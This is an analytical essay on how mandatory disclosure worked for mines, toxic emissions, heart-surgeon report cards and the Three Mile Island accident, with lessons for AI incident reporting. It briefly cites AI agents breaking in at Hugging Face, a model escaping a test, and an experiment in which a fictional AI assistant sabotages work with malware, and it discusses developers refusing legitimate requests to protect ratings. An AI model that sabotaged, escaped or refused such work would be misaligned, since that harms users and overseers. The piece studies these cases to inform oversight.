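Tesla now publishes mileage for its driver assistance, which lets outsiders check its safety claims. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports 950 driver-assistance crashes with air bag deployments in the first nine months of 2026. Its growth figures imply about 350 in the same months of 2025. City driving, which is harder, rose from 36% to 42% of the miles, but this explains little of the increase. Total mileage would have had to grow to roughly 2.5 to 2.9 times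 its 2025 level for crash rates on both city streets and highways to have stayed the same.

Motorhead says mileage grew more slowly than crashes, and concludes that the system became less safe. The 2025 amendment cannot explain the increase in crashes, because companies had to report air bag deployments before and after it. Late reports might explain some of it. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla submitted many reports months after the crashes. If some reports from that year are still missing, the true increase is smaller.

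## Mines, chemical plants and heart surgeons

NHTSA's crash-reporting order applied to all the relevant companies at once, so there are no similar exempt companies to compare them with. Researchers have found better comparisons for three older kinds of disclosure in the United States: mine-safety records in financial reports, factories' toxic emissions, and the death rates of heart surgeons' patients. Serious injuries in mines fell. Reported pollution also fell, but it is unclear how much of that fall was real and how much was due to disclosure. Publishing patient death rates by surgeon seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

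### Safety records that were already public

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Jay Rockefeller, a senator from the state, responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section requires companies that file with the SEC and own an American mine to list serious safety violations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order, which clears miners from an area where a hazard could soon kill or seriously injure them. Both requirements apply even when the information is not material to investors.

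The law revealed almost nothing new, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had published these records on its website since 2000. It usually posted inspection results within a day, sooner than any company's 8-K appeared.

But few people visited the website, and it was hard to use. It listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary. To connect the Jim Bridger mine in Wyoming with Berkshire Hathaway, an investor had to know that PacifiCorp owned two-thirds of the Bridger Coal Company and that PacifiCorp belonged to a subsidiary of Berkshire. The investor would have had to do the same for every other mine, and the average company owned about 24.

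Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this overlap to separate the effect of publicity from that of new information. Using difference-in-differences on data from 2002 to 2013, they compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report to investors with about 23,500 whose owners did not file with the SEC. MSHA's website covered both groups before and after the law.

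| Outcome | Change relative to mines without the new duty |
|---|---|
| Citations for safety violations, per hour of inspection | −11% |
| Injuries causing death, permanent disability or at least a week's absence, per hour worked | −13% |
| Coal mined per hour worked | −7.1% |

The fall in injuries amounts to about one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 full-time workers. But miners also produced less coal per hour. Assuming typical wages and coal prices, labour costs equal about 12.5% of a mine's revenue, so a 7.1% fall in productivity costs about 0.9% of revenue. Christensen and colleagues do not claim to know whether the safety gains were worth this cost.

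The falls in citations and injuries are hard to explain by inspectors treating listed companies more gently once serious violations had to appear in financial reports. If inspectors had downgraded serious violations to minor ones, minor citations should have risen, but these fell too. Inspectors also do not control how many people get hurt. Nor did listed companies start selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners.

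A more serious possibility is that the Upper Big Branch disaster frightened listed companies more than private ones, and that the listed companies would have improved safety even without the law. Christensen and colleagues checked this against the MINER Act of 2006, which applied to all mines and followed fatal accidents in West Virginia that January. Listed and private owners responded alike to that act. This makes it less likely that listed companies reacted more strongly to the 2010 disaster, although that explosion killed twice as many miners as the 2006 accidents.

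### Why publicity made a difference

Since the facts were already public, the improvement must have come from a change in who noticed them or how companies presented them. Investors were one new audience. In the two days from the filing of an 8-K about a dangerous mine, the owner's shares lost an average of 0.41% relative to the market. Owners of coal mines lost 0.77%, while the loss for owners of other mines was indistinguishable from zero. Among companies that filed more than once, the loss was 2.02% for the first report and 0.55% for later ones, as one would expect if the first report was the biggest surprise.

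Before the law, share prices did not detectably react in the five days after an inspector issued an imminent danger order, even though MSHA posted the order online. After the law, they fell by an average of 0.70%. Apparently, most investors had not been reading the website. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the difference between the two periods is significant only at the 10% level.

Mutual funds also sold more shares after an 8-K than after a notice on the website alone. Funds that describe themselves as socially responsible reduced their holdings by 15.7% more than other funds. But such funds owned only about 0.3% of the average company, so their extra sales came to less than 0.05% of its shares and are very unlikely to have forced a company to make its mines safer.

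About three-quarters of the companies never had to file an 8-K about a dangerous mine, so for most owners any pressure from the stock market must have come from the prospect of a price drop or from their regular reports.

Executives may have been the more important audience. Because top managers certify their company's financial reports, they now had to approve its safety record every quarter. They could also compare it with competitors' records, which usually appeared in similar tables. A chief executive who had never looked at MSHA's website could no longer plausibly claim not to know about the violations. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), the published version of the study, calls greater awareness a likely explanation for the results, but it is unclear whose awareness mattered most.

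The answer would affect what a similar rule could do for AI. If share prices produced the improvement, the rule would do little at a company without public shareholders, as Christensen and colleagues warn. If executives' attention produced it, even a private developer might respond to a rule requiring its chief executive to sign a quarterly list of incidents. The list would have to be specific, like the numbers of violations at named mines that mine owners report. A company cannot copy such numbers from a competitor, as it could a general warning about AI.

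### The first Toxics Release Inventory

The Toxics Release Inventory gave the public information about toxic emissions that no earlier record had provided. A 1986 federal law required manufacturing plants above a certain size to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures in June 1989.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that newspapers were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA released the data. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* puts the average loss Hamilton found at 1.20% over six days. For comparison, it cites abnormal losses of about 12% in the month after the Exxon Valdez oil spill and 30% in the month after the explosion at Bhopal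 in India.

The average loss suggests that either the companies as a group polluted more than investors had thought, or investors expected publication itself to cost companies money, for instance through lawsuits and new regulation. If investors had already guessed the average level of pollution correctly and had only learned which companies were dirty, the shares of unexpectedly clean companies should have risen about as much as those of unexpectedly dirty ones fell. All the companies also had the same release date, so other bad news for manufacturers in those six days could account for part of the loss.

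*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* studied a British law that made listed companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions. It found that shares in companies with high emissions for their industry fell relative to the market, while shares in companies with low emissions rose.

According to *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013), investors punished chemical companies for increases in emissions but did not reward them for decreases. A chemical company that cared only about its share price would therefore have had a reason to avoid increasing its emissions but little reason to cut them further. Investors reacted differently in other industries.

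People living near factories also learned about the data. In 1998 the EPA extended the inventory to several more heavily polluting industries, whose figures became public in 2000 (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland). Sanders found that households then revised their beliefs about local pollution, whereas earlier research had found no effect. Homes near the largest polluters lost value, but only within about half a mile. Most neighbours presumably knew already that they lived near a polluting plant and learned from the figures how much it polluted.

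### Whether pollution really fell

Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most when their emissions became public later reduced their emissions more than others in the same industry. This fits the idea that shareholders' losses pushed managers to clean up.

The same result could arise without any pressure from shareholders. Suppose a factory usually releases 100 tons a year but released 130 in the first reported year because of a leak. The unexpectedly high figure hurts its share price. The next year it releases 100 tons again, a 23% reduction, although its managers have changed nothing. Companies with unusually high emissions may also have had cheaper ways to cut them.

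Total reported releases fell by 46% between 1988 and 1995. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, credits the inventory with a significant voluntary reduction beyond what other laws required. But the total is weak evidence of what caused the fall, because there were no figures from before the programme and no comparable factories outside it.

Some of the reduction may not have been real. Many plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report 20% less by choosing a formula that assumes fewer leaks. A plant that makes less of its product will also pollute less, but that isn't an effect of disclosure. Because a lower figure in the inventory doesn't show why it fell, a telephone survey described in *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) asked plants how far changes in their operations and production explained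 the reductions.

Missing reports seem to have been a smaller problem. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many plants that had failed to report, but they were mostly small polluters and barely affected the totals.

Conventional regulation may have caused much of the real reductions. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui linked the inventory to other data on individual oil refineries and found that the fall in their toxic releases was largely a by-product of ordinary pollution rules. A refinery that installs equipment to meet a limit on one pollutant may release less of others too.

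Share prices cannot be the whole explanation either. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied thousands of plants after the EPA added chemicals to the list. Plants owned by private companies, which have no share price to protect, improved faster than those owned by publicly traded companies. Plants close to their company's headquarters also improved faster, perhaps because senior managers paid more attention to them.

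Doshi and colleagues also found that large companies reduced their total emissions without significantly reducing the most harmful ones. In a total measured in pounds, a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, so a company can improve its total by first cutting whatever is heaviest and cheapest to remove. A count of AI incidents that gave equal weight to trivial and dangerous ones would likewise tempt companies to start with the incidents that are easiest to prevent.

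Competitors can be a useful audience for disclosures too. Tomar (2023) found that American industrial facilities reduced their greenhouse gas emissions by 7.9% after a federal programme required them to measure and disclose those emissions. The facilities appear to have used one another's figures to judge their own performance. In the models of technology races, a company that discovers it is behind may cut corners to catch up, whereas a facility that discovers it emits more than its peers can catch up only by emitting less. How rivals respond to a disclosure therefore depends partly on whether it measures progress or harm.

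### Death rates for heart surgery

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing the death rates of patients who had coronary bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. It named hospitals at first and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and surgeons in November 1992. These figures, known as report cards, included risk adjustment, which tries to account for how ill each surgeon's patients were before the operation.

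Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied the effects by comparing changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using national records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994. They followed nearly a million bypass patients and almost 1.8 million people admitted to hospital with a heart attack, some of whom later had a bypass. Most bypasses are planned, so surgeons can usually decline to perform them, but they cannot choose who has a heart attack. The results for all heart attack patients therefore include those whom surgeons turned away.

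The study measured how ill patients were by the amount spent on their hospital care in the previous year, with lower spending indicating better health.

| Patients | Previous year's spending, 1990 | Previous year's spending, 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart-attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
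| Heart-attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients as a group became healthier in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards, but not elsewhere. Heart-attack patients became sicker at about the same rate everywhere, so heart patients in those two states had not become healthier in general, and surgeons there had evidently begun to operate on healthier patients.

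Heart-attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, compared with an average of 13.1%. The increase occurred entirely among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Those who had been, the sicker group, did not have more bypasses and had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor widens the artery from inside. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

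The additional operations did little for the healthier patients, whose rate of readmission for heart failure fell by about 0.2 percentage points. Compared with this group, the sicker patients' readmission rate rose by about 2.3 points, which is large given an overall rate of 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points. Their mortality also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but did not change significantly in another.

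Hospital spending on heart-attack patients in the year after admission rose by about 4%. It rose even for the sicker patients, probably because their complications cost more than the operations they missed would have. The 4% estimate is less certain than the results on health, since it falls to 1.7% and is no longer statistically significant when the only comparison states are Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

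### How a lower death rate can hide more deaths

Earlier studies had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and others in 1994, and Peterson and others in 1998, found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell after the state introduced report cards. Dranove and colleagues found the same when they looked only at people who had the operation, whose mortality within a year fell by about one percentage point.

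Both results can be correct. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of these, 900 are fairly healthy and have a 2% chance of dying if they have the operation. The other 100 are very ill and have a 10% chance of dying with the operation and a 20% chance without it. Surgeons initially operate on everybody, then start refusing half of the very ill patients to protect their ratings.

| | Before | After |
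|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1,000 | 950 |
| Deaths among patients who had the operation | 28 | 23 |
| Death rate for the operation | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Deaths among patients whom surgeons refused | 0 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 28 | 33 |

The death rate for the operation falls, even though five more people die. Someone who saw only the rates would conclude that surgery had become safer, although no surgeon had improved.

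Selection may not explain all of the improvement in New York. Dranove and colleagues cite research in which poorly rated hospitals changed how they cared for patients and highly rated ones gained market share. Their own study's main results on health cover only patients who had had a heart attack. These were about a quarter of elderly bypass patients, so the results leave out most of the people whom surgeons might have refused. Only two states published these report cards, so other changes in those states could have contributed to the results, but the shift in who received bypasses and the rise in complications remain when the analysis allows for separate trends in the two states.

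### Why risk adjustment did not prevent this

Risk-adjusted ratings account for how ill a surgeon's patients are, but only as far as the records show. If the state expects 10% of a group to die and 10% do, operating on them leaves the surgeon's rating unchanged, so refusing them would not improve it. But surgeons can see risks that the records omit, so they may still be able to improve their ratings by refusing patients who are more ill than their records show.

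Suppose the formula predicts a 6% death rate for patients with diabetes, but the true rate is 3% for mild cases and 9% for severe ones. A surgeon who operates on 100 mild cases will lose about three patients instead of the predicted six, and so appear twice as good as average. An equally skilled surgeon who operates on 100 severe cases will appear 50% worse than average.

Even with a perfect formula, surgeons would have some reason to refuse risky patients, because ratings rest on small numbers. If an average surgeon performs 150 operations a year and each patient has a 3% chance of dying, four or five deaths are typical. In about one year in twelve, chance alone will produce eight or more, a death rate of at least 5.3%. A surgeon who fears appearing at the bottom of a published list has more to lose from bad luck than to gain from good luck, and very ill patients make a bad run more likely.

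Weaker surgeons have an additional motive to avoid difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues think the difference between good and poor surgeons is probably greatest in those cases. If so, a poor surgeon who takes only easy cases will be hard to tell from a good one.

### Who read the ratings

The public ratings were supposed to help patients choose, but few patients used them. In a survey of Pennsylvania bypass patients that Schneider and Epstein published in 1998, only 12% knew about the ratings before their operation. About 1% knew the correct rating of their surgeon or hospital and said it had much influence on their choice.

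Doctors paid more attention to the report cards. In an earlier survey by the same researchers, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Surgeons who disliked the ratings may have exaggerated, but the hospital records are consistent with the survey.

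The ratings therefore changed behaviour mainly because the people being rated reacted to them. The possibility of public embarrassment was enough to make a surgeon react, even one who had lost no business. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) notes that both patient selection and improvements in quality appeared when report cards were public, so public release may have been essential. If so, keeping report cards confidential would prevent some of the harm but also remove much of the pressure to improve.

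Teaching hospitals in the two states began to treat sicker heart-attack patients, and they are often better equipped for difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues regard this movement of patients as a benefit of the report cards, though it did not outweigh the harm they found.

### Counting the people turned away

Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. A hospital rated on all its heart-attack patients could not improve its figures by refusing to operate on the sickest, because their deaths would count either way. California and Wisconsin published such report cards in the 1990s, based on less detailed records. The researchers found no consistent evidence that doctors there avoided sick patients, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points compared with states without report cards. This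 is a small test, because California's report cards began only in 1994, the last year of the data.

An AI developer rated on its number of incidents could also turn away risky cases, such as requests from security researchers, whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Safety filters already caused such refusals when Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and a rating that ignored refusals would give developers another reason to make the filters stricter. The people refused help would not appear in the figures, just as the patients whom surgeons turned away did not.

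However, refusal is not always harmful. A surgeon who refuses a very ill patient may deprive them of the best available treatment, but outsiders are probably better off if a developer cancels a test because it cannot contain the model safely. To tell harmful refusals from beneficial ones, a regulator would need to know what a developer declined to do and why, as well as how many incidents it had.

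## How one accident changes beliefs about a whole industry

The mine owners, factories and surgeons in these studies reacted to figures about themselves, but a company can also lose value, customers or freedom to operate because of someone else's failure. The best-studied example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which lowered the share prices of utilities far from Pennsylvania and led to stricter rules for all of them. In recent experiments, people have also generalised from one AI system's failure to other AI systems.

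### The accident and an earlier near miss

On 28 March 1979 a valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. But it took days to establish how serious the accident was, and officials still feared an explosion over the weekend.

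The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators there made the same mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they noticed in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so when the accident happened. The people running the Pennsylvania reactor never received this strong evidence about their own reactor.

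### Which utilities lost value

Bowen, Castanias and Daley studied 83 utilities in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983). *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island* (Aktar, 2005) reports that shares in these utilities lost an average of 4% within five weeks. Shares in utilities with at least 20% of their capacity in nuclear power lost 6.6%, and shares in those with Babcock & Wilcox reactors lost 6.9%. Hill and Schneeweis compared 34 nuclear utilities with 30 others and also found the largest losses among those most exposed to nuclear power.

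Investors therefore distinguished nuclear utilities from others, but hardly distinguished between reactor designs. The extra 0.3 percentage points for Babcock & Wilcox's customers is surprisingly small, given that they owned the reactors most like the one that failed.

In Aktar's own analysis of 88 utilities, the average abnormal return over the first four days was only −1.0%, so much of the loss probably came later, as investors learned more. A utility with 40% nuclear capacity, another nuclear plant under construction and a history of trouble with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lost about 6 percentage points more than one with none of these.

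The accident may not explain all of this. *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* points out that two weeks earlier, the NRC had ordered five nuclear plants to shut while it re-examined their safety standards. Investors may still have been reacting to that news.

*An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (Chen, Linke and Zumwalt, 1983) disputes that the accident hurt other utilities. It followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for 60 weeks after the accident and found no lasting abnormal returns in either group. The plant's owner, General Public Utilities, had a cumulative abnormal return of −122% after a year. The loss can exceed 100% because it is a sum of weekly returns. Even this loss was not statistically significant once the study allowed for a change in how the share moved with the market.

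The test was too weak to settle the question. After the accident, the nuclear group's weekly abnormal returns had a standard deviation of about 2%, so chance alone would typically move a 60-week total by about 15%. A 6.6% loss in the first five weeks would be too small to distinguish from that variation. The accident clearly hurt the plant's owner, which cut its dividend and warned shareholders in May 1979 that it might go bankrupt.

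The Energy Information Administration's *Investor perceptions of nuclear power*, which covers 1978 to 1982, suggests that the Three Mile Island accident did lasting damage to investments in nuclear utilities. It calculates that an investment in the average nuclear utility on the day before the accident lost 10% relative to one in a non-nuclear utility. Some of that loss came from later news, when investors realised in 1980 that cleaning up after such an accident could cost more than $1 billion and that insurance would not fully cover it.

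Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) warn in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* that the choice of benchmark can also hide contagion. If an accident takes 10% off the owner's value and 4% off every other utility's, a researcher who compares the owner with an index of utilities will report a loss of 6% and miss the harm to the others.

### Safety and the cost of new rules

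An accident at another company can reduce a company's value even if investors remain certain that its own plants are safe. After Three Mile Island, utilities with Babcock & Wilcox reactors had to shut them down temporarily and make changes. The NRC stopped licensing new reactors for months, and then required every operator to improve its training, control rooms and emergency plans. An investor who expected these measures had good reason to sell shares even in a careful utility.

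The 1986 Chernobyl disaster makes the two reasons easier to tell apart. The Soviet reactor's design was fundamentally different from that of almost all American reactors, so its explosion provided little evidence about their safety. Aktar still found that 99 American utilities lost an average of 2.1% in the days after the news, and that utilities with more exposure to nuclear power lost more.

| Nuclear share of the utility's fuel | Average abnormal return |
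|---|---|
| More than 40% | −2.6% |
| 20% to 40% | −1.9% |
| Less than 20% | −1.6% |
| None | −0.2% |

Utilities still building nuclear plants lost 4.5%, and those already in trouble with regulators lost 5.6%. Both groups depended on decisions that officials had yet to make, which suggests that investors worried more about how officials would respond than about the physical safety of the plants. The number of people living near a utility's plants made no detectable difference to its loss, which is consistent with investors fearing industry-wide rules rather than another explosion.

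### Public opinion and reactor orders

In July 1977, 69% of Americans polled by CBS News and the New York Times approved of building more nuclear power plants. In April 1979, a few days after the Three Mile Island accident, 46% did. The fall of 23 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but the accident may not explain all of it. The polls were 21 months apart, and *The China Syndrome*, a popular film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident.

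Reactor building in the United States was already declining before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the accident made the decline worse. New orders had fallen from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected and reactors were becoming more expensive. Utilities cancelled orders for 117 reactors between 1972 and 1990, according to *The economic consequences of regulatory accounting in the nuclear power industry*. More than 40 of those cancellations came before the accident. Someone who compared only the years before and after 1979 would greatly overestimate the accident's effect.

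### Hostages of each other

In December 1979 the utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. They reasoned that one careless operator could make them all lose investors, public support and perhaps their licences. The political scientist Joseph Rees later titled his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The law also required all reactor owners to help pay compensation after a large accident at any one reactor.

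An example shows why such a body can improve safety. Suppose an accident costs the company responsible 100 and each of nine other companies 5, and that a precaution costing 8 would reduce the chance of an accident by 7 percentage points. The precaution would save the company only 7 on average, so the company will not take it on its own. The industry would save 0.07 × 145 ≈ 10, so the other nine have a reason to insist on it.

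INPO inspects each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. The grades are not public, but the utilities' chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and an insurer that the utilities own considers them when setting premiums. INPO also circulates accounts of equipment failures and near misses, as Babcock & Wilcox failed to do after the incident at Davis-Besse.

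Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably contributed to the drop, but the NRC was also tightening its rules during those years.

Private pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO's criticism had far more effect after the shutdown. It sent a damning letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

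### Experiments on algorithms and people

In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with a total of 3,724 participants to test whether people generalise more from an algorithm's mistake than from a person's. In a typical study, half the participants read that an algorithm had miscalculated people's government benefits in one state, while the other half read the same story about a human employee. On a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), the first group then rated how likely an algorithm in another state was to make mistakes, and the second group did the same for another employee.

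| Subject and participants | Number | Rating of another algorithm | Rating of another person | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits, online workers | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security, representative US sample | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud, people in technology | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits, online workers | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |

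The effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings, was 0.35. This effect is modest, since a randomly chosen participant from the algorithm group would give a higher rating than one from the human group about 60% of the time. People who scored well on a test about AI showed the effect as strongly as everyone else.

Participants seem to have generalised because they thought algorithms were all alike. In another study, with 403 participants, some read that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms and that the algorithms had very little in common. These participants gave the second algorithm an average rating of 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. Those who did not read this gave it 5.28. In a further study, participants were less worried about a second algorithm if a human would make the final decision.

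However, nobody in these studies rated a second algorithm without first reading about a failure. Participants may have expected algorithms to make more mistakes than people regardless of what happened in the first state. The study about contractors makes this less likely, since a general distrust of algorithms should have persisted after the explanation. But that explanation nearly told participants which answer to give.

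*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included the missing comparison. Its 684 participants read about an assistant called Ezal, which was either an AI or a human. Ezal either deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for missing a deadline, or installed ordinary software and did its job. Participants then rated how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally, again from 1 to 7.

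| Group rated | After Ezal's sabotage | After ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, if Ezal was an AI | 3.61 | 2.51 |
| Humans in general, if Ezal was human | 4.15 | 4.05 |

The sabotage raised the rating of AIs by 1.1 points, about 40% as much as it raised Ezal's own, but made no significant difference to the rating of humans. The double standard is in how much one case changed people's minds. Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs less likely than humans to behave immorally.

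In an earlier experiment by Manoli and colleagues, with 720 participants, the assistant had no name and people rated only chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The sabotage lowered opinions of chatbots by 1.2 points and of human assistants by 0.8, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not fit easily with Longoni and colleagues' results. People may generalise about any narrow group they don't belong to, whether or not its members are machines.

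It can also be reasonable to learn more from one AI than from one human if you know of fewer AIs. Suppose someone has heard of ten AI systems, one of which misbehaved. If an eleventh misbehaves, she should raise her estimate of the misbehavior rate among AIs from 10% to 18%. If she has also known 1,000 people, 100 of whom misbehaved, and the next person misbehaves, she should raise her estimate for people only from 10% to 10.1%. Still, Ezal was fictional, so the story gave readers no real evidence about either group.

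Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes a study in which people concluded too much from an AI's failure at tasks that humans find easy. One developer's model may therefore harm the reputation of AI more by failing at a task that people find easy than by failing at a difficult one.

*When Algorithms Go Bad* (Journal of Marketing, 2021) reports that consumers forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. But someone can blame a company less for an algorithm's mistake and still expect other algorithms to make the same one.

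No published experiment appears to have shown people a real incident report from an AI developer, varied how much the report disclosed, and asked what they thought of other developers. A useful experiment would have four groups. The first would read about no incident, and the second would read only that an incident had happened. The third would also learn that the cause was unique to that developer, while the fourth would instead learn that other developers used the same faulty supplier. If opinions of the other developers were equally lower in the second and third groups than in the first, the third group would be ignoring the cause.

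### When contagion is justified

An accident at one company justifies doubts about others to the extent that they share what went wrong. *Contagion Effects In The Chemical Industry* compares investors' reactions to the Bhopal gas leak across two groups of chemical companies: those that used the same family of hazardous substances as the Bhopal plant and those that did not. Larger losses in the first group would suggest that investors considered the cause of the accident. Equal losses would suggest either that they did not or that they expected new rules for all chemical companies.

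Suppose an AI developer reports an incident caused by a testing contractor. Two of the developer's five rivals use the same contractor and each have an 80% chance of the same problem, while the other three each have a 10% chance. If a customer knows these figures but not which rivals use the contractor, her best estimate is 38% for each rival. That is less than half the actual chance for the two that use the contractor and almost four times the actual chance for the other three. If she learns which rivals use it, the average squared error of her estimates falls from 0.24 to 0.12, scoring each rival as 1 if it has the problem and 0 if it doesn't.

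The example is close to what happened in 2026, when one testing company was involved in incidents at several AI developers. Reporting only that a model escaped from a test encourages readers to blame all developers equally. To assign blame more accurately, readers need to know whether the fault lay in the model, its training or the test, and who supplied the part that failed. They also need to know which of the usual safeguards were in place, because an accident that happens despite good safeguards is worse news for other developers than one that happens without any.

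An accident can have several causes, each relevant to different companies. At Three Mile Island, the reactor's design mattered most to other customers of its manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. But many operators of other manufacturers' reactors had also been taught to worry too much about overfilling, so the accident revealed a risk at their plants too. A report that named only the relief valve that stuck open would have wrongly reassured people about those plants.

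A complete report from one developer can't show whether its rivals have the same problem if they keep their suppliers and methods secret. Each rival will want to say that it is different, and the contractor experiment suggests that people may believe this without evidence. A regulator or an independent auditor would have to check the claim. Incident reports to the EU's AI Office include the root cause, so officials there could compare developers, but the public could not.

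### Policing and silence

Companies that fear one another's accidents can try to prevent them or keep them quiet. Suppose each rival loses 5 units of value if an incident is disclosed right away, and 10 if it comes out later and the industry appears to have hidden it. The rivals will prefer silence if the chance of exposure is below one half. Nuclear operators could not count on silence, because the NRC had its own inspectors and a serious accident was hard to hide. Silence is more tempting for AI developers, because most of the evidence of a failed test is on their own computers.

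A private body such as INPO lets companies learn from one another's near misses without alarming the public. This improves safety if members act on what they learn. But outsiders still cannot tell a well-run company from a badly run one, so careful operators continue to suffer for the mistakes of careless ones. Publishing INPO's grades would help careful operators, though it might make plant staff less candid with inspectors.

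AI developers may find it harder to police one another than the utilities did. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies, so one could not take another's customers after an accident. AI developers compete directly and may gain from a rival's trouble. Johannesson and colleagues give the example of the chipmaker AMD, whose shares rose in 2020 after Intel announced delays. A developer that expects to win customers from a rival's incident has less reason to help prevent it or hide it, and may be the first to tell a journalist.
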